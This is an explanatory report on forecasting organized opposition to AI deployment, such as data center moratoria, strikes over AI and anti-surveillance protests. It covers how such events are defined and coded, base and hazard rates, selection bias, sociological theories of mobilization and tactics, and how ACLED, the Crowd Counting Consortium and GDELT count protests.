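# Forecasting organized public opposition to AI deployment from protest and strike records

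## What counts as organized opposition to AI, and who records it

Organized opposition to AI is collective action by people who coordinate to stop, delay or change an AI deployment. Deployment means putting into use an AI system or its infrastructure, such as a data center, software that sets nurses' shifts, a fleet of robotaxis or a network of cameras that read license plates. People oppose deployments by demonstrating, striking, suing, petitioning, voting and, in rare cases, committing sabotage. Opinion alone, such as telling a pollster that AI is worrying, doesn't count. Most acts of opposition are recorded in newspapers, court dockets, council minutes or government labor statistics, and researchers use these records to study when opposition arises and to estimate where it will arise next.

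Suppose a forecaster asks whether a county that has just learned of a planned data center will restrict data centers within six months. "Restrict" could mean a permanent ban, a moratorium (a temporary legal pause on approving or building a type of project), a new noise limit or the refusal of a single permit. GatherGov (2026), a company that tracks local government meetings, found moratorium-related activity in 1,030 US jurisdictions after January 2026 and "concrete action" in 632 of them, but it counts both staff studies and adopted ordinances as concrete action. The forecaster therefore has to name one dated event, such as the first adopted ordinance.

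A forecaster must also define the at-risk population, meaning all the places where the event could happen, including those where it never does. Here that is every county with a newly announced project and no restriction so far. The six months also need a starting point. Developers often take options on land and negotiate in private long before residents hear anything, so counting from the public announcement gives a different answer than counting from the first rumor. Finally, somebody has to keep a record that can settle the question, such as Moratorium Nation (2026), a public inventory of local pauses. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) makes all of these choices explicit. It covers 3,222 counties and county equivalents month by month and looks for the first dated restriction by any local government in each, so a city council's pause counts for its county.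 Its window is the announcement month and the five months after it.

### Who objects, and what they want

Residents near data centers are the most visible opponents in the United States. Their recurring grievances are electricity bills, water, noise, land use, tax breaks and distrust of technology companies and their owners (Spotlight PA, 2026). Even within one town, some residents want the project gone, while others want time to examine it or a better deal (Miklian). A six-month pause gives residents the time they asked for but does very little for those who want no data center.

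Workers tend to argue about the terms on which AI is used. In Japan, the union JMITU petitioned a Tokyo labor commission to make IBM disclose the data behind an AI system that helped set wages. The case ended in an agreement in the union's favor, according to Molnar's *The World Is Already Resisting AI* (2026). About 15,000 New York nurses went on strike in early 2026, with AI as one issue among several, and won AI safeguards in their contracts, according to The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), a running log kept by a group of researchers. Some employees object to what their employer's AI does to other people. More than 1,000 Amazon workers signed a letter in 2025 demanding, among other things, that AI not be used for violence, surveillance or deportation.

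Artists want consent, payment and a limit on replacement. The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023, partly for contract terms that would stop studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts. British authors have campaigned against the use of their books to train models. Campaigns over training are a borderline case because training comes before deployment, but they count here because a win would change what a company may put into use.

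Privacy campaigners usually want a system switched off or a contract ended. In the United States, many of them now target Flock, a company that sells license-plate cameras to police. ACLED, a nonprofit that records protest and political violence around the world, noted a surge of anti-Flock protests in August 2026. In Brazil, the project O Panóptico monitors facial recognition in public security.

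Groups worried about extinction have the broadest demand. They fear that people could lose control of very capable AI and die as a result, so they want developers to slow down or stop. PauseAI, which began in 2023, asks for an international halt to the training of more powerful systems. Because these groups oppose the technology wherever it runs, they aren't tied to one place or employer, which makes their actions harder to forecast with methods that work by county or workplace.

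The definition applies even if these people don't form one movement. In 2025 Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, argued in Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* that strikes, walkouts and local campaigns over AI remained "disparate and localized" and had not connected. That may have been right, but many of these actions would still count, because forty neighbors who coordinate against one building are organized even if they have no ties to the Writers Guild.

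### Catalogues of resistance

Several people have tried to map the whole field. Can Şimşek and Ayse Gizem Yasar did so in a 2025 report, *From Rejection to Regulation*, which HIIG's *AI resistance* (2025) summarizes for the Berlin internet research institute of that name. They survey six areas: the creative industries, migration and border control, medical AI, higher education, defense and security, and environmental activism. They also give five reasons why people resist:

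- socio-economic concerns, such as the loss of jobs
- ethical problems, such as opaque or biased systems
- safety risks, above all in health care
- threats to democracy and sovereignty
- environmental damage

The typology is useful for sorting motives, but it defines "resistance" very broadly. It includes scholarly critique and data poisoning, in which artists alter their images almost invisibly so that models trained on them go wrong. An artist who does this alone is resisting AI but has not joined in collective action. The six areas also have gaps, since neither a dockworkers' strike over automated cranes nor a campaign against robotaxis fits any of them.

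The AI Resist List is a public database that the journalist Karen Hao built with the Distributed AI Research Institute and other partners and launched in May 2026. It has roughly 30 examples of resistance and eight "Possible Futures", projects that try to build alternatives, according to Hao's launch note (quoted in spitevillage, 2026, *Karen Hao's AI Resist List*). The list sorts its entries by nine "pillars" that hold up the AI industry: narrative, funding, data, data centers, resource extraction, labor, adoption, surveillance and policy. It also sorts them by four modes, taken from the title of the paper *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining*. Entries range from a lawsuit over a planned data center in New Mexico to an action in Quilicura, a municipality outside Santiago, Chile, where residents posed as a chatbot for twelve hours and answered 25,000 prompts by hand.

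Neither catalogue can supply a base rate, which is how often an event happens among all the cases in which it could have happened. The front page of The AI Resist List describes the project as a selected sample, "not meant to be comprehensive", and Ruth and Meyers (2026), who both worked on it, call it a "curated journalistic resource" in *Tech Futures*. The team chose entries to show variety. It contacted every group before publication and, with one exception, left out any that did not consent. It also deliberately favored the Global Majority (broadly Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East), which accounts for nearly six in ten of the entries tied to a region. Those are sensible choices for a project meant to encourage people and keep them safe. But the list leaves out towns where a data center was built and nobody objected, so it lacks the full set of cases needed to calculate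 a rate. A catalogue does give forecasters an inventory of tactics to look for.

A stricter rule for what gets in does not cure this. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, admitted a case only if identifiable people took concrete action and put specific demands to an identifiable company or authority. That rule threw out manifestos, scholarly critique and general online discussion. They gathered candidates from a database of AI incidents, two earlier studies and the press, had 87 after removing duplicates, and ended with 43. They stopped collecting once further cases no longer added anything new to their categories. For a typology that is the right moment to stop. For a rate it is hopeless, because the size of the collection then depends on how varied the cases are and hardly at all on how common they are. (They also count regulators among those who contest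 AI. A regulator acting alone is not organized opposition in the sense used here.)

### When a protest about bills is a protest about AI

Suppose sixty people stand outside a county building with signs about their electricity bills, which they expect a proposed data center to push up. Whether this counts as opposition to AI depends on how the coder classifies protests. It counts if the coder goes by the target, since the data center is AI infrastructure, but not if the coder goes by the claim on the signs. If the coder goes by the protesters' motives, the coder can't determine the answer from news reports.

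Surveys give some idea of how much this matters. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found 71 percent of US adults against a local AI data center in March 2026. In April, Gallup asked people to explain their view in their own words, and half of the opponents mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy. According to The Washington Times (2026), 14 percent expressed general negative views of AI. Thirteen percent named specific worries about AI. Gallup did not publish the overlap between these two groups, so the blogger Andy Masley puts the share who raised AI at all between 14 and 27 percent. He concludes that the backlash is mostly about data centers themselves.

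Some evidence suggests that opposition to data centers is partly about AI itself. The Week's *The data center backlash* reports a survey by the consultancy Milltown Partners in which only 8 percent of data center opponents lived near one, while 63 percent had a negative view of AI. People with no data center nearby can hardly be reacting to its noise, but they may be worried about their bills, which can rise a long way from the site. Their negative view of AI may also not be why they oppose the building. Answers also depend on how the question is asked. When the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* showed people a list of five factors, including AI development, close to 80 percent said they had weighed all five. People tend to tick everything on a list, but an open question captures only what comes to mind first. The truth about motives probably lies between what the two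 methods suggest, and most protesters likely have several.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition to local data centers rose from 49 percent in the spring to 61 percent in the summer, while expectations of AI's effect on the country stayed flat. Heavy users of AI opposed local data centers about as much as people who never used it. A rising count of data center protests is therefore weak evidence that the public is turning against AI in general.

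The number of protests recorded as opposition to AI can depend heavily on the coding rule, as one day in July 2026 shows. Data center opponents held 142 protests in 42 states that day, according to Reuters' *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026). Humans First, a group co-founded by an early leader of the conservative Tea Party movement, coordinated them. Its call to protest, quoted by TechRadar, named both the expansion of data centers and "the dangerous AI systems being built within them". A coder who goes by that call would count all 142 protests as opposition to AI, while one who goes by the placards in each town might count far fewer. ACLED's *United States and Canada Overview* (2026) groups such demonstrations by their target and attributes them to concern over power, water and land.

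Other cases are harder to classify. The researchers who keep the log of AI contestation ask whether action against ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, counts as anti-AI activism because the agency uses AI. Counting it would add a large number of immigration protests to the series. Baumer, Cha and colleagues, in *Exploring Resistance and Other Oppositional Responses to AI*, deliberately use an inclusive idea of AI to bring people together for an academic workshop, but one that broad would make a time series unusable. Infrastructure poses a similar problem, since the earliest pauses in Moratorium Nation concern cryptocurrency mines in Washington State.

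This section's definition classifies opposition by its target, so it includes the sixty people with their electricity bills. This suits forecasts of whether a deployment goes ahead, because a county board's no vote stops construction regardless of what voters think of AI. For forecasts of support for limits on advanced AI, the opponents' stated claim matters more, and a good dataset records it in a separate column.

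### How an event becomes a row

A protest-event dataset has one row per protest, coded by date, place, claim and tactic. Coders search for public evidence of protests, such as news stories, posts in Facebook groups and photographs of the crowd, and some projects also accept submissions from the public. The Crowd Counting Consortium, a joint project of Harvard and the University of Connecticut, publishes only records that it can verify, and asks anyone who submits one for a source that others can check. It includes marches, demonstrations and riots but not meetings, panel discussions or town halls. Fifty residents who fill a zoning hearing in matching shirts are therefore not recorded, though they would be if they stood outside with signs. This leaves a large gap in the record of opposition to data centers, much of which takes place at hearings.

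Official statistical agencies count strikes as work stoppages, a term that also covers lockouts by employers, and they set a minimum size. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists a major stoppage when at least 1,000 workers stay out for at least one full weekday shift, so a walkout over AI by forty video game testers would not be listed. The bureau's staff find stoppages through news reports and other public sources, then record the employer, union, industry, place, dates, number of workers and days of work lost. The listing does not include the issue in dispute, so researchers have to identify strikes over AI from contracts, union statements and press reports.

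### Base rates, hazard rates and selection bias

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 counties, developers announce data centers in 100. Within six months, 12 of those 100 counties adopt a restriction, as do 18 of the other 900. The base rate is 12 percent for counties with an announcement, 2 percent for counties without one, and 3 percent (30 out of 1,000) for all of them together. The question at the start of this section was about counties that have just learned of a project, so 12 percent is the starting point when nothing else is known about the county.

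A base rate over six months hides the timing. The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given month if it has not happened before. Say that 2 of the 100 counties act in the first month, 4 in the second, 3 in the third and 1 in each of the last three. The hazard in the first month is 2/100, or 2 percent. In the second it is 4/98, about 4.1 percent, because two counties have already left the pool. By the sixth month it has dropped to 1/89, about 1.1 percent. To get back to the chance of a restriction at some point in the window, one multiplies the monthly chances of *no* restriction and subtracts the result from one:

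P(restriction within 6 months) = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h₆)

That again gives 12 percent with these figures. A constant hazard of 2 percent would give 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11.4 percent.

Hazard rates are worth the trouble because they account for unfinished cases. Suppose another 50 counties learned of a project only last month, and one of them has acted. If an analyst pools them with the others as though their six months were over, the rate falls to 13 out of 150, under 9 percent, though nothing about the counties has changed. In a hazard calculation, each of the 50 counts only for the one month observed so far. With data center proposals arriving as fast as they did in 2026, a large share of any sample is unfinished.

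Selection bias is error that arises because some events or cases are more likely than others to be recorded. In the earlier example, 12 of the 100 counties adopted restrictions. Newspapers cover all 12, since a vote to halt a data center is news, but they cover only 18 of the 88 counties where nothing happened. A researcher who relies on newspaper reports therefore finds 12 restrictions in 30 counties and reports a rate of 40 percent, more than three times the true rate of 12 percent.

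The same error can create a false trend. If 50 protests take place each year, but coders record 20 in the first year and 40 in the second because reporters have become interested in the subject, the dataset will show protests doubling when their number hasn't changed. One way to check is to compare the series with a source that doesn't depend on reporters' interest, such as the minutes a county board must keep regardless of attendance.

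## Theories of when people organize and how they choose tactics

A base rate gives every county with a newly announced data center the same odds of organized opposition. To do better, a forecaster needs some idea why people organize in one county but not in another with much the same complaint. Sociologists use the term "mobilization" for the step from a shared grievance to collective action. Their theories differ mostly over which of the things mobilization requires is scarce: anger, organizers and money, a government that might give way, or the knowledge that other people are angry too.

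### Grievances and resources

In *Why Men Rebel* (1970), the political scientist Ted Gurr argued that people rebel out of relative deprivation, the gap between what they think they deserve and what they think they can get. Poverty alone doesn't produce that gap. A translator who trained for years and now loses clients to software is more likely to feel it than someone who never expected steady work. If Gurr is right, opposition to AI should grow with job losses and be strongest among people who had counted on the work.

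McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, doubted that grievances matter so much. They cited several studies that found little or no link between deprivation and outbreaks of protest, and they were willing to assume that every society has enough discontent to supply a movement if somebody organizes it and pays for it. One of their examples is the American campaign for Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. The elderly needed money for medical care, but they began to lobby as groups only after a bill was before Congress, and a lobbying organization set up by the union federation AFL-CIO organized them.

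If a campaign stops a data center, every neighbor benefits, including those who never came to a meeting, so each has a reason to let others do the work. Resource mobilization theory tries to explain who contributes anyway. McCarthy and Zald expected movements to grow with a society's spare time and money. They also gave a large role to "conscience constituents", people who support a cause without standing to gain from it directly. On this view, laid-off call center workers will produce less organized opposition than one would expect from their number unless a union or a foundation takes up their case. A well-funded campaign can also form around a harm that has few victims so far.

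In some cases the two theories make the same prediction. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, applies this literature to AI and notes that many of the workers it affects are highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize than the workers earlier machines displaced. These professionals had high expectations, so Gurr's theory would also predict protest. A better test would compare two occupations that AI threatens equally, only one of which has a strong union.

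McCarthy and Zald called their theory partial and drew mainly on American groups of the left. The theory can also mislead a forecaster who looks only for established organizations. Jenkins (1983) accepted in *Resource Mobilization Theory* that people can mobilize disruption without a formal organization. A neighborhood chat group, for example, may be enough to fill the room at a public hearing.

### Political openings

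Political opportunity means the features of a political system that make collective action more or less likely to succeed. Meyer and Minkoff (2004), in *Conceptualizing Political Opportunity*, credit the political scientist Peter Eisinger with the first explicit use of the idea. Eisinger deliberately excluded riots from his study, *The Conditions of Protest Behavior in American Cities* (Eisinger, 1972), although Meyer and Minkoff describe his work as an attempt to explain them. Assistants read local newspapers from 43 cities for May to October 1968 and found 120 protests against city governments, schools and police.

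Eisinger found more support for the hypothesis that protest peaks where government is partly open to influence than for the hypothesis that it peaks where government shuts people out and they have no other way to be heard. Under the first hypothesis, protest looks futile or dangerous when government is closed, and people can get what they want by asking when it is very responsive. Eleven of the 17 cities with an elected mayor had three or more protests, compared with 8 of the 26 run by an appointed manager, whom voters can't remove. Black residents protested more in cities where their share of council seats was closer to their share of the population. But protest was also more common where managers, business owners and officials made up a small part of the workforce, which Eisinger took as a sign that few people held the resources behind political power.

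This evidence is only suggestive. The correlations are modest, and three features of city government together explained just 17 percent of the variation in protest. The peak in protest at intermediate levels of openness is also largely inferred from signs of openness and closure that occur together. The study's record of outcomes may be as useful to a forecaster. Officials met or spoke with the protesters in 69 of the 120 cases and made concessions in 18.

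In a 1982 book on the civil rights movement, the sociologist Doug McAdam argued that a political opening does little unless people already have organizations, such as churches and colleges, and come to believe that change is possible. Tarrow's *Power in Movement* explains the rise and fall of movements by changes in political opportunities and constraints. Herbert Kitschelt used the idea of political opportunity to compare anti-nuclear movements across countries.

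Applied to AI, the theory implies that opposition should concentrate where an official can still reject a project and hasn't yet decided. A project that needs a rezoning vote from a county board in six weeks, with two members wavering, should draw more opposition than an equally unpopular project that needs no vote. Preemption, in which a state takes the decision away from the county, should eventually reduce opposition at county meetings. But the same people may then go to the state capitol, so a forecaster who watches only the county could wrongly conclude that they had given up.

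### Blame and hidden opinion

Sociologists David Snow and Robert Benford studied framing, the work organizers do to give events a meaning that people will act on. Organizers have to say what is wrong and who caused it, propose a remedy, and give people a reason to join. For example, higher electricity bills have many causes, but once a campaign attributes them to one planned data center and publicizes the date of the vote, residents know whom to blame and when to show up. Jedlička makes a similar point about layoffs, arguing that whether AI caused them matters less than whom the public holds responsible. If so, opposition should follow blame more closely than measured harm. One could test this by comparing layoffs of equal size, some of which the employer attributes to AI and some to weak sales. Researchers would need to code the frames before they know the outcome, because almost any slogan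 looks well chosen after a campaign succeeds.

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for people professing a view they don't hold because stating their real one seems risky. When many people do this, each overestimates how much support the existing order has. A small event then lets a few speak up, others learn that they are not alone, and a regime that looked secure can collapse within weeks. Kuran used the idea to explain why the Iranian revolution and the fall of communism in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone.

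The idea that people hide their opposition fits some AI disputes much better than others. Most American adults already tell pollsters that they oppose a local data center, so there can't be much hidden opposition left to reveal. People are more likely to hide their opposition in an office where promotion depends on enthusiasm for AI. The gap between the number of employees who oppose AI in an anonymous survey and the number who will sign their names to a letter would roughly measure how much opposition is hidden there.

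### How one person can stop a riot

Kuran's cascades depend on people watching one another. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, modeled this mathematically by giving each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must join before that person will. The threshold is the point at which the benefits of joining start to outweigh the drawbacks, and it differs from person to person. Teachers without tenure, for instance, should have higher thresholds for a strike than tenured teachers, because being one of a few strikers is more dangerous for them.

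In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people in a square, each person has a different threshold, from 0 to 99, for how many others must be rioting before they join. The person with threshold 0 starts alone by breaking a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and the process continues until all 100 are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody joins because everyone else needs to see at least two rioters first. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, too little for an opinion poll to detect. Yet a newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as a radical mob and the second as mostly law-abiding people with one troublemaker among them.

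In general, let r(t) be the share of the crowd that has joined by step t, and F(x) the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

If 60 percent of the crowd have joined, the share at the next step is the share with thresholds of 60 percent or less. The process stops when F(r) = r, where r is the share who have joined and F(r) is the share with thresholds of r or less. In the altered crowd, it stops as soon as 1 percent have joined, because only 1 percent have thresholds that low.

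Granovetter got the same result when the thresholds were less evenly spaced. He gave 100 people thresholds that follow a bell curve around an average of 25. If the standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) is below about 12.2, the riot stops growing at roughly six people or fewer. If it is slightly higher, nearly everyone joins.

Friendships also affect whether people join. Someone with a threshold of 50 percent stays out of a crowd where 48 of 100 people have joined. But suppose that person has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom have joined, and gives each friend twice the weight of a stranger. The perceived share is then 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, so the person joins.

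Forecasters can't rely on opinion data alone, because two crowds with almost the same opinions can behave quite differently. A poll can show that two towns dislike data centers equally, but it doesn't show whether either has the few people who will protest first. A town can also be quiet even though its residents are unhappy. Granovetter showed that chance alone can produce such differences. In a city where people's thresholds (the number of others who must be rioting before they join) run evenly from 0 to 99, about half of randomly formed crowds of 100 would end with no rioters or just one, because they happen to lack someone willing to go first or second.

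The number of gatherings also affects how likely a town is to have a large riot. If each gathering has a 10 percent chance of turning into one, a town with ten gatherings has about a 65 percent chance of at least one large riot (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Similarly, a county that receives ten data center proposals could see more large protests than a neighbor that receives fewer, even if its residents are no angrier.

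Granovetter's model assumes that people follow their thresholds exactly, but occasional mistakes can make large groups easier to predict. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated people who sometimes joined too early, held back, or dropped out after joining. At the critical threshold spread of 12.2, only a quarter of groups of 100 reached nearly full participation when everyone followed the rule perfectly. With an average error rate of about 3 percent, all of them did, because someone always joined by mistake when the cascade would otherwise have stopped. Groups of ten stayed hard to predict because they had fewer chances for such a mistake. Mistakes could also start a cascade in a group that lacked enough instigators.

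If real crowds behave like the simulated ones, participation in a big city should be easier to forecast than a walkout in a ten-person office. But nobody has measured the thresholds of people who oppose AI, and everyone in the simulation can see what the whole group is doing, unlike employees scattered across remote offices.

### Why groups reuse the tactics they know

Thresholds concern whether people act. The sociologist Charles Tilly used the idea of a repertoire, the set of tactics that a group knows and is willing to use, to explain how they act. *From Mobilization to Revolution* (Tilly, 1978) emphasizes how small this set is. Most Americans know how to hold a demonstration, even if they have only seen one on television. Hardly any know how to organize a mutiny or would think of breaking machines, though both were once standard practice somewhere.

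People carry out familiar tactics better and have some idea how the police or the employer will respond. Tilly proposed comparing how readily a group adopts tactics similar to those it has used before with how readily it adopts unfamiliar ones that would serve the same purpose. If only efficiency mattered, familiarity would make no difference. Tilly expected most organized groups to strongly favor familiar tactics, with some room for new ones. He also expected groups that stay in the same position of power for a long time to become more rigid.

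Repertoires change, usually when people adapt an existing tactic. French villagers used to mock cuckolds and badly matched couples with a noisy serenade called a charivari, and in the early nineteenth century they began to use it against unpopular officials. Tilly named five influences on what a group will do: its ideas of justice, its daily routines, its internal organization, its past experience and the repression it faces. Law can strongly affect the choice of tactics. When European governments legalized strikes in the 1860s and 1870s, workers almost stopped attacking employers and their property.

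We can use this to predict what different opponents of AI are likely to do. It helps to ask what each group can withhold from the company (its leverage) and which institutions have to hear its complaints (its access).

Nurses and screenwriters can withhold work that is hard to replace at short notice. They also have unions and contracts with end dates, so they are likely to strike, mostly when a contract runs out. Freelance illustrators and novelists have no common employer to strike against, but they own copyrights, so they are likely to sue. Residents near a planned data center have no labor to withhold, but the developer often needs a permit, and the board must hold a hearing before granting it. Residents will probably object at the hearing first, then turn to the courts or the ballot if the board approves the project. Privacy campaigners will probably concentrate on the council meeting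 at which a city renews its camera contract.

Groups that fear human extinction from AI have the least leverage and access. The company may be in another state and needs nothing from them, and no board has to hear them. They will probably rely on demonstrations, lobbying and acts of personal sacrifice. Jedlička mentions hunger strikes aimed at halting the development of the most advanced AI. Sabotage will probably appeal mainly to people who lack both leverage and access and have an unguarded target within reach, such as a roadside camera. Even then it should be rare, because few groups have it in their repertoire. Attacks on AI targets should be more common where the law forbids strikes or a state has abolished local hearings.

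These are tendencies, and groups mix their tactics. People with good political access also protest. *Racial Differences in Protest Participation* (Eisinger, 1974) used surveys from Milwaukee to challenge the view that people protest because they lack conventional means of influence.

Tilly's evidence on strikes includes many studies which found that strikes rise when the economy expands and fall when it contracts, because workers act on old grievances when they have a good chance of winning. Strikes over AI should therefore be most frequent when employers are short of staff, and a wave of AI layoffs might even reduce them. In twentieth-century Britain, strikes increased as union membership grew, whereas in Sweden they declined, because Swedish unions could get results through a friendly government and central negotiation. A low count of AI strikes in Sweden would therefore be weak evidence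 of how Swedish workers feel about AI.

### Protest cycles and escalation

Protest comes in waves, and researchers call the rise and fall of each wave a protest cycle. When one group makes gains with a tactic, similar groups conclude that their own employer or council may be vulnerable too. The wave later subsides as some people win concessions and others tire or become afraid.

Escalation is a move to larger, more disruptive or more violent action, and it can come after a protest cycle has peaked. In *Unwanted Children*, Della Porta and Tarrow (1986) studied political violence in Italy between 1966 and 1973. They argue that violence tends to grow as mass participation falls. Moderates leave first, which leaves a smaller and more committed core, and rival factions compete for the remaining supporters by showing that they are willing to use more extreme tactics.

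*On Violence and Repression* (della Porta, 2014) adds the role of the police. Comparing left-wing, right-wing, ethnic-nationalist and religious groups, it finds that activists usually turn to violence gradually, as repeated clashes with police and political opponents make harsher methods seem justified. Eventually a splinter group goes underground, and most clandestine organizations began as splits within larger movement organizations. One would expect closed political systems to have fewer and smaller protests, but more violent ones. Some cases do not fit this expectation, such as the Basque separatist group ETA, which became more violent while Spain was becoming a democracy.

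These studies select cases in which violence broke out, so they can't show how often protest waves end in violence. Della Porta describes that outcome as uncommon, and violence occurred at only 7 of the 120 protests in Eisinger's cities. Violence may also need a separate forecasting model. Eisinger argued that protesters try to limit their risks while violent actors accept enormous ones, so conditions that predict marches may not predict riots. Earlier studies supported this by finding that riots depended on little except the size of a city's Black population. But Lieske, in *The Conditions of Racial Violence in American Cities*, examined 334 disorders in 119 cities and found some evidence that a closed political system was a cause.

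The cycle theory implies that the risk of violence over AI does not necessarily fall as marches shrink. A forecaster should track the number of violent acts as well as their share of all actions, because the share rises when peaceful protesters stop coming, even if the number of violent acts stays the same.

### Radical flanks

A militant minority can help or hurt the rest of its movement, which sociologists call the radical flank effect. The effect is positive when the militants make moderates look reasonable, so that officials and donors prefer to deal with the moderates. It is negative when the militants discredit the whole cause and give its opponents an excuse to refuse everyone. For example, if some activists chain themselves to the gates of an AI company while another group is asking it to accept outside safety tests, the company might invite the second group in to isolate the first,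 or it might stop talking to both.

The classic evidence that radicals can help moderates comes from donations. Herbert Haines studied the funding of civil rights organizations from 1957 to 1970 and found that outside donors gave more to moderate groups as others became more radical. According to the reading list for *Soc 924*, a University of Wisconsin–Madison course, Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert later confirmed that elite money went mostly to moderates. However, donations are only one measure of success, and they might have risen anyway as civil rights became the country's leading issue. Whether a radical act helps or hurts moderates probably depends on how violent it is and on whether the public can tell the radical and moderate groups apart.

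### Explaining the past and predicting the next case

All of these theories can be criticized for working better in hindsight. *Political Opportunities and African-American Protest, 1948–1997* (Jenkins, Jacobs and Agnone 2003) reports that critics call political opportunity theory ad hoc and poorly measured, and say it fails to separate opportunities from other causes of protest. With Eisinger's hump, for example, one can explain a quiet city by saying that its government is too closed for protest or so open that nobody needs it. Thresholds have the same problem because an observer learns them only when people act, and Kuran concluded that revolutions will continue to surprise us.

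One reply is to fix the measures in advance and test whether they track protest over many years. Jenkins and colleagues did this with annual counts of African-American protest over half a century and found evidence that divided government created openings for protest. Another reply is that the theories were never meant to predict the dates of particular protests. Meyer and Minkoff say political opportunity theory aims to predict how protest varies over time and between institutions. A theory can do that, and make a forecaster's probabilities for each of 100 counties more accurate, without identifying the county where protest will break out.

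The reply is only partly convincing, because a model that fits fifty past years may still fail the next year. Testing the theories therefore requires stating their predictions before the results are known. The table lists pairs of predictions that can't both be right about the same case.

| Question | One prediction | Rival prediction | What would decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where will opposition arise? | Where AI destroys the most jobs (Gurr) | Where people can see a planned site and officials have yet to vote (political opportunity, framing) | Layoffs, project announcements and protests by county and month |
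| Which of two equally threatened occupations will act? | The one whose members lose more than they expected (Gurr) | The one with the stronger union or richer allies (McCarthy and Zald) | Strikes and contract terms by occupation |
| When will workers strike over AI? | When layoffs mount (Gurr) | When employers are short of staff (Tilly) | Strike dates set against unemployment |
| What follows when a state overrides its counties? | More local protest, out of frustration | Less local protest, because the county can no longer decide | Local protests before and after the state law |
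| What will a group try after a defeat? | Whichever tactic works best elsewhere | A tactic it has used before (Tilly) | Each group's tactics in order |
| What comes before a sudden surge? | A rise in private anger (Gurr) | Little change in private opinion, but more people voicing it (Kuran) | Anonymous surveys and signed letters |
| When is violence most likely? | At the height of mass participation | After participation has fallen (della Porta and Tarrow) | Crowd sizes and attacks by month |
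| What happens to moderates after a militant act? | They gain money and meetings (positive flank effect) | They lose both (negative flank effect) | Donations and official meetings before and after |

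## Counts of demonstrations against AI and data centers

To choose between theories of mobilization, a researcher needs to know how many protests took place, where and when. Three datasets could supply those numbers for AI protests: ACLED, the Crowd Counting Consortium (CCC), and the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone (GDELT), which software compiles from news worldwide. They draw on different sources and have different criteria for including events, so their totals for the same day can differ.

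### How each project counts

ACLED covers more than 200 countries and territories, and its US data start at the beginning of 2020. It includes a protest only if at least three people took part, and it records a protest lasting several days as a separate row for each day. The monthly US totals combine peaceful protests with violent demonstrations. Each row has a short written summary, called the Notes, which analysts must largely rely on to find protests about AI.

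The Crowd Counting Consortium (CCC) covers only the United States, from 2017 on, and searches more kinds of sources. According to its public dashboard, *US Protest Events*, staff combine an automated crawl of print and broadcast news with Google News searches, organizers' calendars and the social media accounts of activists and independent journalists. Those accounts often reveal events that commercial outlets miss.

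The CCC also labels each protest by political issue, by the wording of its claim and by "valence" (left, right or other). Data center protests can be hard to classify as left or right. The New Republic's *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But* describes one in Kenilworth, New Jersey, where a *New York Post* writer said the crowd looked like "mostly lefties", though a right-wing nonprofit had called the protest. *Will historic protests against ICE shape the midterms?* (Chenoweth, 2026) measured immigration protests as a share of all left-leaning protests. The same method would leave out an unknown number of data center protests.

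Most protests in Donald Trump's second term have had democracy or the presidency as a primary claim, according to Chenoweth. A tally by primary claim will therefore miss a "No Data Centers" sign at an anti-Trump rally, but a search for any mention of data centers may find it.

GDELT's software scans news in many languages to identify who did what to whom. It assigns each action a code from a standard list, which has separate codes for demonstrations, hunger strikes and blockades but none for data centers. No person checks each record, so GDELT is fast and broad, but it can also record a story about a past protest, or a politician's remark about protesters, as a new event.

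### How big the crowds are

The CCC has a crowd size for only about 30 percent of its events, and large and well-covered gatherings are much more likely to have an estimate. (Raw Story's *Explosion of protests in Trump 2.0 prove experts were dead wrong* puts the share at 41 percent for the more than 40,000 protests up to the end of January 2026.) If 30 out of 100 protests have reported crowds, averaging 200 people, an analyst who assumes that the other 70 were the same size would estimate a total of 20,000. But if those 70 drew 30 people each, the true total would be 6,000 + 2,100, or 8,100.

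ACLED used to copy the crowd size from the source, or enter "no report" if the source gave none. In July 2026 it replaced this with five ranges (ACLED 2026): "very small" (fewer than 20 people), "small" (20–99), "medium" (100–999), "large" (1,000–9,999) and "massive" (10,000 or more). A BERT-type language model, an older and smaller kind than today's chatbots, assigns the range based on the Notes.

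If the Notes give no size, the label is "small" by default. ACLED reasons that reporters usually mention the size of a big protest and that very small protests are much rarer. The model is right 98 percent of the time, and its mistakes are almost always in a neighboring range. That figure measures how well the model reads the summaries, not whether the reporter counted properly. The change also makes turnout harder to study, because a protest of fifty people and a protest whose size nobody reported now have the same label, and readers need the Notes to tell them apart.

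This matters for protests against AI because so many of them are tiny. The table sorts reported turnouts into ACLED's ranges.

| Action | Date | Reported turnout | ACLED range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center protest, Atlanta | July 18, 2026 | about 12 | very small |
| Data center protest, Tyler, Texas | July 18, 2026 | about 12 | very small |
| Data center protest, Imperial County, California | July 18, 2026 | about 50 | small |
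| Data center protest, Kenilworth, New Jersey | July 18, 2026 | dozens | small |
| Anti-Flock event, Marietta, Georgia | August 18, 2026 | about 110 | medium |
| Protest outside Flock's convention, Atlanta | August 19, 2026 | about 80 | small |
| Anti-Flock event, Madison County, North Carolina | August 19, 2026 | about 30 | small |
| PauseAI protest against Google DeepMind, London | June 30, 2025 | about 60 | small |

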